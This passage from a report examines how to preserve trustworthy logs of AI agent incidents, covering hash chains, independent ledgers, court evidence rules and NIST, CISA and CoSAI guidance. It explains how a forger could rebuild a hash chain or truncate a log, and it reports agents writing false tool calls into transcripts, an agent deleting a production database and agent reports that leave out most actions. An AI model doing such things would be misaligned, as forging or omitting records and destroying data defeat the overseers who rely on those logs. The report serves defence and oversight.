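| 2 | Agent exported file 48213 | b71c | Agent exported file 48210 | 05de |
| 3 | Export succeeded | 88e2 | Same | c4d0 |

An investigator recalculates the hashes from the start. The first matches, but the second comes out as 05de instead of b71c, so the check fails at record 2. If the forger also replaces b71c with 05de, record 2 passes but the check fails at record 3, because its stored hash, 88e2, depended on b71c. Once the forger replaces 88e2 with c4d0 as well, the whole chain passes, and only someone who had kept a copy of 88e2 elsewhere could detect the change.

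The Agent Audit Trail stores the hash of each record inside the next one, so a change to any record except the last can be detected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness in their own hash-chained log. They edited or deleted a record at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events, and the chain revealed the change at nine, missing only the final record. The 90% detection rate overstates the chain's protection, because an attacker who understood it would target the final record.

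### Canonical records, signatures and deletion

Two programs can write the same data in different ways:

```
{"tool": "export_file", "file": "48213"}
{"file":"48213","tool":"export_file"}
```

Both lines mean the same thing, but their hashes differ because the text is ordered and spaced differently. RFC 8785 defines a canonical form of JSON, the data format in the example. It sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces and sets one way of writing numbers, so that different programs calculate the same hash for the same data. Sharif requires this form for every record. Converting a record to another format, such as OCSF, still changes the hash, so a company has to keep the original to check the chain.

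The draft also allows a digital signature on each record. The software hashes the canonical record without its signature field, signs that hash with a private key and adds the signature to the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. Sharif puts the total time for hashing and signing at about two milliseconds a record, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

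In the draft's basic procedure, the agent signs records with its own key, so an attacker who took over the agent could probably sign false ones. For agents with verified identities, Sharif recommends that a separate gateway or monitoring program write the records and sign them with a different key.

Privacy law can require a company to delete a record, which would break the chain. The draft replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" containing the original hash, so checking software can accept the gap. But a company could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing export. An investigator would know that a record had existed and what reason the company gave for deleting it, but could not read the record itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid breaking the chain by encrypting the sensitive contents, storing them separately, and including only their hash in the chained record.

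### What a chain cannot show

A valid chain shows that the records are consistent with one another. The table lists four problems it doesn't reveal, and whether an outside copy or a signature would reveal each one.

| Problem | Outside copy of the latest hash | Signature with a key the forger lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The harness never logged an event | No | No |
| The harness wrote a false entry at the time | No | No |
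| Someone removed the last records | Yes, if the copy is more recent than those records | No, because the remaining signatures are still valid |
| Someone changed a record and rebuilt the chain | Yes, if the copy is more recent than the changed record | Yes |

The third problem is that records can be removed from the end of a log without breaking the chain, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The screening system it describes can therefore check a log against a latest hash and record count stored elsewhere. The Agent Audit Trail recommends a closing record for every session, which would make a missing end more obvious, but a crash can also leave a session without one.

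An outside copy can also reveal when a company shows different logs to different people, such as one version to a customer and another to a regulator, each with a valid chain. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking the chain alone never detected this, but comparing the logs with hashes on a public blockchain always did. Each test was run only once, on simulated data, and the researchers did not test cheaper kinds of outside copy.

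The copy has to be kept somewhere the operator can't change it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Bindschaedler et al., 2026), an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. The paper suggests using a timestamping authority or a public log of hashes if the parties have agreed on one in advance, and a blockchain if they haven't.

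Publishing every hash separately would be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead combine the hashes from each batch of 100 records in pairs until only one is left to publish, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The company can later prove that a record was in the batch by revealing about seven other hashes, without showing the other 99 records. They estimate this would cost $2.30 for 100,000 records on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one record a second, up to the last 100 seconds of activity would not yet be covered by a published hash.

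An outside copy of the hash does not reveal events that were left out or recorded falsely from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

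Records can also be wrong by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in the saved records showed that they were incomplete.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found the grading software's actions listed as the agents' own in public records from TAU-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service tasks. To score an agent, the software carried out the correct actions itself, and the system added them to the agent's list. Of 2,334 records from the airline tasks, 68% contained actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls but appeared to have done everything correctly. Adding a hash chain to these records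 would have preserved the mistake.

### Comparing the log with another record

An investigator can find missing and false entries by comparing the agent's log with one that somebody else wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose agent has a signed, hash-chained log of three emails. The log passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway logged four emails from the agent's account.

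Even then, the investigator doesn't know who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it outside the logged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the question open until another record is available, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway. The two logs also support different kinds of conclusion. One email that clearly broke the firm's policy disproves a claim that the agent always followed it. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that the gateway captured every email.

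Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons on coding agents. Their sandbox kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the messages between the harness and the model and the programs that ran. The researchers then removed, changed or invented one entry in copies of the harness's records. By comparing each record with the ledger, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. They had set the comparison rules before collecting these records.

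People and models were much worse at detecting altered records without the ledger. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, a model that rarely raised false alarms detected 49%, and groups of three people deciding by majority detected 37%. Models that read the ledger alongside the record were no better at identifying the fault in a run, so the ledger's value seems to come from comparing the two systematically.

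The ledger also exactly matched the model provider's stored copy of every call. In the support-agent case, the provider's copy could therefore serve as the second record of what the model received and returned, as long as the provider hadn't deleted it. The storage service's log would serve as the second record of the export. Without these two records, the company would probably have only the harness's own log. Dai and colleagues used language models to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

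### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose building this comparison into the agent's own system. Their Agent Execution Record, which they published in March 2026 while at Oracle, has the agent write down the intent of each step, the tool calls it made, what it observed and what it concluded. Three programs separately capture what happened:

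- A proxy records each request and response between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol.
- A trap in the command shell records each command, with its arguments and the time, before it runs.
- A file watcher records when files appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read these captures but not change them. After the session, a program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's account. It looks for calls that appear in only one of the two, then checks whether the tool names and inputs match. In one example, an agent reports searching for a problem in Montreal, but the proxy recorded a search in Ashburn.

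The reconciler gives the account a fidelity score from 0 to 1, based on how many tool and shell calls appear in both records, how often the tool names match, and how many calls the agent invented or left out. If the captures contain 11 calls and the agent reports ten, nine of which match, then the agent has reported 82% of the real calls (9/11), invented one and omitted two. Vispute and Kadam do not publish a formula for combining these figures into one score.

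A high score could mislead investigators. An agent that correctly reported 99 calls and left out the hundredth would score well even if that call was the export. The list of mismatches would be more useful than the score.

Vispute and Kadam report no fidelity scores from real or simulated incidents. Their only figures are storage estimates for an illustrative ten-step investigation, which would need 25 to 130 kilobytes in their format and about 560 kilobytes as saved copies of the agent's full state. They planned to measure fidelity across many investigations and to have experts judge whether the stated intent was correct in 50 randomly chosen steps. The captures can't be used to check intent because they show only what the agent did.

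The design has two other weaknesses. The captures are independent of the agent but not of the company, which builds the system and could edit the results. They may also miss some activity. For instance, the shell trap would record that the agent started a Python program, but not every connection the program then made. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes recording activity from the kernel, the central part of the operating system. This method logs which files an agent opens, which programs it starts and which hosts it contacts, and it logs the same for any program the agent launches. These records are more complete than a list of tool calls but harder to interpret, because one tool call can cause many low-level events.

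Some independent recording is clearly necessary, because agents' own reports leave out so much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and found that reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, so any readable summary would omit most of them. Vispute and Kadam ask for a log entry at every step, which should capture far more than a summary written at the end, but they have not measured the difference.

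### What courts ask of machine-generated records

Courts have long accepted computer logs as evidence. The rules vary by country, but courts usually ask whether the log is authentic, whether the system that made it was reliable, and who has held it since.

To authenticate an item in US federal court under Rule 901, a party must offer enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. For example, an engineer could testify that a file is the support agent's log from 5 October. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify a machine-generated record or a digital copy in writing, so a witness is often unnecessary. Matching hashes are a common way to show that a copy is exact. A hash chain and an outside timestamp can also show that the log has not changed since a certain date.

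An authentic log can still be wrong. Rule 901 lets a party authenticate the result of a process by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. A company relying on a SWE-agent log would have to address the finding that the program sometimes drops tool calls. A second record would help, as would tests of how often the program makes mistakes.

US courts also restrict hearsay, which is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what was stated is true. Several appeals courts have held that data a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. A log may also contain people's statements, such as a customer's message or an employee's approval, and these may need a separate exception to the hearsay rule. Dai and colleagues use "hearsay" to mean any record that only its own writer supports. That definition is useful for judging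 how far to trust a log, but it isn't the legal test.

The person offering the log should be able to document its chain of custody. In US courts, a gap in that chain often affects how much weight the evidence gets, not whether the court admits it. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, retired litigator Ralph Losey warns that a screenshot "is not the whole proof" and argues that organisations should preserve the raw records and the context needed to connect them.

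Many of the problems with an agent's log can affect any log. Clocks drift, programs lose entries, administrators can edit files, and the records of one event may belong to several companies. Intruders deleted logs long before they used AI. Courts and forensic investigators have established ways to deal with these problems, and hash chains and timestamps help with agents' logs for the same reasons they help with others.

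A newer difficulty is that an agent may write the log of its own actions. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's chat interface records that an employee confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of approving it. The confirmation shows only that something happened in the interface under the employee's account. A court would reasonably give more weight to the permission server's record, because the agent doesn't write it.

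It can also be harder to tell which agent did something. Losey recounts that during the July intrusion, one agent warned that anyone could post on the message board under another agent's name, and the agents discussed signing their messages. An accurate log of the board would prove that a message existed, but not that the named agent wrote it.

An agent's reasoning trace resembles a witness's explanation of a decision. It may not count as hearsay under the rulings on machine-generated data, but nobody can cross-examine the agent, and the explanation may be wrong. A court could accept the trace as an accurate copy of the text the model produced without accepting the explanation as true.

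The log may also lack the evidence needed to settle a legal question. Solozobov examined three public incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents ran destructive commands. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. The records documented each destructive action, but no single record established what authority the agent had to take it. A lawsuit could depend on that authority, so a company needs to preserve the agent's permissions and any human approvals as carefully as its tool calls.

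The analysis of the log may be harder to defend than the log itself. In 2025, the committee responsible for the US federal rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The rule would be unlikely to cover a simple access log, but it might cover a timeline that a language model assembled from thousands of entries. Losey advises keeping any AI work used to reconstruct an attack. In the support-agent case, that would mean recording the analysis model's version and saving its instructions, inputs and outputs, since the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone challenges the timeline.

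## What standards bodies and industry groups have produced

Government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have begun to advise companies on what their AI agents' logs should record, most of it in 2026. A court can decide how much weight a log deserves, but by then it is too late for the company to record what it left out.

### NIST's workshop and report

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in standards, response frameworks and the equipment of incident response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" that responders carry to a victim's site. Raunak and Cihon presented these instructions at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient.

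In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report on how organisations monitor AI systems after release (NIST, 2026). It summarises three workshops and a literature review, which produced repeated calls for more guidance, including on monitoring incidents.

More than 400 people took part in the May workshop, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin that announced the resulting report, Internal Report (IR) 8621, on 2 November. NIST's agenda lists a day of talks and a panel, followed by an hour of group discussion. The report's findings are therefore the views of people who work on the problem rather than test results.

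According to an account of IR 8621 by ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, participants agreed with the laboratory researchers that incidents are hard to reproduce. They also warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection or an agent's unauthorized action. They recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", which would record activity in an AI system's reasoning and execution.

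They also wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. These would help people compare incidents but would not help an investigator match the underlying logs.

Participants said that suppliers such as model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records. They asked for contracts with audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence. Resellers are a particular difficulty because a customer that buys access to a model through one may have no contract with the provider.

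### A road map without dates

IR 8621 also describes what NIST plans to do next.

| Planned work | What it might cover |
|---|---|
| SP 800-61, on incident response | A Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B for harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions |
| SP 800-92, on managing logs | Events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, the origin of data, and forensic evidence |
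| SP 800-150, on sharing information about threats | The technical evidence and context that organisations need to exchange after an AI incident |
| Tracing and observing AI systems | Common concepts and working practices |
| A community of interest | Lessons from incidents, practice exercises and gaps for later guidance to fill |

The road map sets no deadlines, MeriTalk reports. NIST's earlier revisions have been slow. The last two editions of SP 800-61 came out in 2012 and 2025, according to Nelson's history of the document, and NIST first issued a draft replacement for SP 800-92 in 2023. Work on AI incidents may go faster, since the White House asked for it and NIST helped publish the October practices within about five months of the workshop.

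A revised SP 800-61 may still be too general for investigators. The 2025 edition leaves out how-to detail, and a Part A in the same style could recommend preserving evidence without listing what to preserve. SP 800-92 is a more natural place for such a list.

Neither MeriTalk nor ExecutiveGov names SP 800-86, NIST's 2006 forensic guide, among the guides that NIST plans to examine. If NIST doesn't update it, investigators will have new NIST advice on responding to agent incidents and keeping logs, but not on forensics.

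Some of the planned work had already begun. The road map includes voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their task during training and evaluation. These principles closely match the practices published 17 days earlier. NIST also plans to convene its AI consortium's Task Group 8, which covers agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. Its members had already commented on the October practices, according to The Vanguard USA.

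### What the October practices ask operators to keep

NIST, NSA and CISA's October practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), give more direct advice on evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten, including those on preserving evidence.

| Evidence to preserve | What an investigator might learn from it |
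|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the same model behaves the same way again |
| Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | When in training the behavior appeared |
| The environments in which the agent ran | What the agent could reach and which flaws it could use |
| Sandbox and network logs | Which commands ran and which outside systems the agent contacted |
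| Rejected actions and tool calls | What the agent attempted without success |

Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they have no effect. Suppose the support agent had tried three times to export a whole folder before it exported one file. A log of only completed actions would make the agent look much more restrained than it was.

Operators need to preserve this material only to the extent necessary to investigate the incident. That limit makes sense for checkpoints, which are very large. Fifty checkpoints of a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up 100 terabytes. But operators have to decide what is necessary before anyone knows the cause, and they may not be able to recreate a checkpoint they have deleted.

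Operators should also keep tamper-resistant, timestamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's trajectory, tool calls and reasoning traces. Agents should not be able to access the logs or interfere with the monitoring. Such logs would have made it easier to find the false tool calls that some agents put in their transcripts in July 2026.

People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the model involved in the incident should cross-check them. This would have removed one doubt about the July investigation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts of an attack it had taken part in. Another developer's model could still misread a transcript, or refuse to read it as hosted models did for Hugging Face, so a company needs to test one before an incident.

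After an incident, operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Hugging Face's co-founder asked for such records after the July attack.

Before restarting an agent, operators should check that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way is to replay the incident by feeding the agent's recorded actions to their monitoring software. This works even if the agent might act differently the next time, but the record has to be complete enough to replay.

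### What the practices leave to the operator

Under the practices, a log is good enough if someone can reconstruct the events from it. The practices do not prescribe a record format, and the operator is the first to judge whether a log meets the standard. An operator could reasonably claim that the July transcripts meet it, even though their times are approximate, because Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of the intrusion from them.

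"Tamper-resistant" is open to interpretation too. A hash chain might qualify even if the operator keeps the only copy of the latest hash, which would let an insider rebuild the chain unnoticed.

NIST, NSA and CISA say some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but they leave severity scores to future work and say each organisation should set its own in the meantime. One developer might therefore treat an agent's unauthorized email as minor and keep little evidence, while another saves the model's weights and the whole environment.

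An article in the National Law Review points out that the practices also don't mention legal privilege. It advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. A company that does this to keep its analysis confidential may hesitate to give victims the timeline that the practices call for.

### Whether the practices neglect victims

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the October definition is also chief operating officer of the company, which sells incident response services and so has an interest in how victims prepare. In his TechRadar article, he says that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He argues that the practices therefore leave out the organisations that need help.

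The text only partly supports him. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. They tell operators to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and the later practices cover notifying victims and sharing evidence with them. But these instructions are for operators, and would have been of little use to Hugging Face in the first days of the July intrusion, when it had to decide what to save from its own systems without knowing whose agents had broken in.

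NSA issued separate guidance jointly with CISA and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommending security measures for organisations that use agentic AI services. The victim of an incident may not use such services.

The objection about identity records is stronger. Practice 3.2 lists four layers for operators to monitor: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. It omits the identity layer, which includes the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. Identity providers keep their own logs of these, which the agent normally doesn't write. In the support-agent case, such a log might show that the agent's permission to export files was granted that morning, and by whom.

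The practices partly address identity. Practice 1.1 limits an agent's access to what its task requires, and operators should revoke any credentials an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the document refers to a report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens. But an operator could follow all this advice without keeping a record of how the agent used a token.

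Advice from NIST's own workshop supports the critic on this point. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), advised organisations to catalog their "non-human identities" before an incident. His list includes service accounts, keys, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services. IR 8621 also recommends stronger governance of the accounts and permissions that agents use. AWS sells cloud services and has its own interests, but the case for identity records doesn't depend on Mitiga.

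The critic also notes that operators following practice 6.4 need to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". A victim must revoke any tokens in its own systems, which it can do much faster if the operator's first warning lists the accounts the agent used.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that works under the standards organisation OASIS. Its workstream for cybersecurity defenders produced the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) almost a year before the October practices came out. The framework gives defenders playbooks for particular attacks, such as prompt injection, poisoned training data and false entries planted in an agent's memory.

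The framework also lists what responders should preserve, including the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the model's raw outputs, records of tool use and snapshots of embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and an agent's retrieval store uses them to find relevant documents. If someone later alters the store, a snapshot can help the investigator work out which document the agent would have retrieved at the time.

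CoSAI's playbooks follow CACAO, an OASIS format that lets security software read and share the steps of a response. The framework is the only document in this comparison with a machine-readable format, but that format describes the responders' steps, not the evidence. Software could carry out an instruction to save the support agent's tool records, but the file would still be in whatever format the harness used.

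The playbooks are also less useful if nobody attacked the agent. If the support agent misread an ordinary complaint, the list of evidence would still apply, but a responder following a playbook for prompt injection would look for an attacker.

### Japan's approach book

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need to detect them and limit the damage as well as try to prevent them. Its approach book, AI-IRS, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

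AI-IRS proposes judging AI systems by their observability and controllability. For the support agent, observability would include whether staff can see which tickets it read, and controllability whether they can stop its exports without shutting down the whole support service.

AI-IRS is intended for senior managers, incident response teams and policymakers. According to Japan AISI's summary, it is not a list of best practices. An organisation could use it to decide whether an agent is ready for use, but an investigator would still need to work out which records to collect.

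### CISA's logging architecture

CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture*, published in August 2026, covers government computer systems in general. It gives more practical advice on storing logs than the other documents and is the only one that is mandatory. The architecture and the White House memorandum behind it bind only the federal government, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

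The government issued its previous logging rules in 2021, after several agencies found they lacked the logs to investigate attacks such as the SolarWinds breach, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The rules required agencies to keep priority logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. The White House withdrew the rules in May 2026 because most agencies could not afford to keep so much data or found it impractical. The new baseline is six months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable ones.

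For agent incidents, even the shorter period would be much better than the typical 90 days. The three victims would still have had about two months to search their earliest records when Google confirmed its model's breaches. In the example of the note planted in March, the company could no longer search that month's records in October but could still retrieve them.

CISA's third kind of storage holds evidence that nobody can alter. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes dividing data into searchable, retrievable and immutable categories as a way to control costs, because only some records need the most expensive treatment. The company might keep the times and names of the support agent's tool calls searchable, move full contexts to the archive, and, once someone reports the export, lock all records from that day.

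CISA also warns against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in an analytics platform. These platforms often process records as they arrive and can lose detail. If the company had kept the support agent's original span, for example, an investigator could recover the identifier that the OCSF conversion dropped.

CISA treats AI output from log analysis as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. A timeline that a model builds from 17,000 log entries therefore can't replace the entries. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to an agent's summary of its own work.

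Agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *White House Revamps Federal Cyber Logging Rules*, they must then reach basic, intermediate and advanced standards within 120, 180 and 320 days. An agency that submitted its plan on the last day would have until mid-March, mid-May and early October 2027. Private companies have no such deadlines, but CISA has published two checklists that anyone can use. One covers the design of a logging system, and the other tests whether the logs are timely, detailed and usable.

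| | October practices | CoSAI framework | Japan's AI-IRS | CISA logging architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Security teams | Managers, response teams and policymakers | US federal civilian agencies |
| Evidence | Weights, checkpoints, environments, logs, reasoning traces and rejected calls | System prompts, raw outputs, tool records and embedding snapshots | General criteria, mainly observability | Logs that agencies choose for monitoring and investigation |
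| Format | Left to the operator | CACAO, for the response steps | Left to the organisation | Collection suited to each source, with shared processing afterwards |
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding on federal agencies |

### ISO and the forensic bodies

ISO and IEC have been developing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. A finished standard could supply some of the detail that the EU's AI Act leaves open, but a general standard for AI systems might not cover everything that matters for agents, such as one agent delegating work to another. Raunak and Cihon's list of resources for discussion at NIST's workshop included ISO/IEC 25870, the planned standard on incident reports, but not the logging standard.

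Their list also included nothing from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, or from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The workshop's agenda lists no speakers affiliated with either group. These absences are only weak evidence that the groups have no guidance on agents, because NIST could have overlooked it or chosen other material for a one-day event. But the workshop was partly about finding existing playbooks, so guidance in wide use would probably have been mentioned.

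A magazine article published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, proposes a "Reasoning Forensics Black Box" that would keep an unalterable record of an agent's reasoning so that investigators could audit its intent. The article calls this a mandatory control for agents with high levels of authority, though an article can't make it mandatory. It also says the black box would give companies a legal safe harbor, which only a law or a court could provide.

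### Where the guidance agrees and conflicts

The October practices and CISA's architecture both call for checking an AI system's analysis before accepting it as fact. Both also treat the logging system as a target of attack. CISA wants agencies to protect it like any other critical security system, and the October practices add that an agent's outputs may contain attacks on the software monitoring the agent.

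CISA is moving agencies away from storing large amounts of data without a clear use, while the October practices call for keeping a wide range of material. A company could reconcile the two by keeping modest logs in ordinary use and saving everything as soon as it suspects an incident. This works only if the ordinary logs already include short-lived evidence such as the agent's context, because a later preservation order can't recover it.

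The guidance conflicts more sharply over shutdowns. The October practices call for automatically stopping the affected agent and pausing similar ones, while Japan AISI warns against suspending too much. A laboratory can pause an evaluation with little effect on the public, but a hospital or bank that pauses every agent using the same model might cause more harm than the original incident. Participants in NIST's workshop suggested a middle approach, in which responders withdraw particular permissions from an agent. In the support-agent case, the company could remove the agent's permission to export files and let it keep answering tickets.

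The guidance also conflicts on what a record of reasoning can prove. AI-IRS describes the reasons for an AI system's decisions as unobservable. The October practices ask operators to keep reasoning traces, which is compatible with AI-IRS if investigators treat the traces as evidence to test. The ASIS article goes further and treats recorded reasoning as the "why" behind an action. The hint experiments are evidence against this.

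### Work that has no owner

Of the things still missing, shared terms are the easiest to supply, and CISA already uses them for ordinary attacks. Its revised incident form takes terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can spot attacks on different organisations that may belong to the same campaign. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) gives the official estimate of 30 minutes to prepare and complete a report.

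The form asks about malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. An agent that exports a file after misreading a complaint doesn't fit any of these well. Since voluntary reports about control incidents go to NIST and NSA, companies could report an event like the July intrusion to different agencies in different terms, and nothing would link the reports unless the companies added a common reference.

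None of the four documents in the table provides an identifier that follows an action from one company's log to another's. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to match their records in July using the stolen credentials, but an agent that uses its own valid account leaves no stolen credentials to match. NIST's planned work on tracing AI systems could cover this, but a NIST guide alone would not ensure that a model provider, a customer and a storage service record the same identifier.

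Investigators still lack a standard procedure for requesting evidence, a gap that Dehghantanha and Homayoun identified. The October practices give advice on transcripts and the workshop gave advice on contracts, but neither helps a victim that has no contract with the operator and needs it to preserve a record due to be automatically deleted at midnight. Such a request would have to identify the records, the period and the requester, and the recipient would need a way to verify that it was genuine. Otherwise an attacker could use the procedure to obtain a company's logs.
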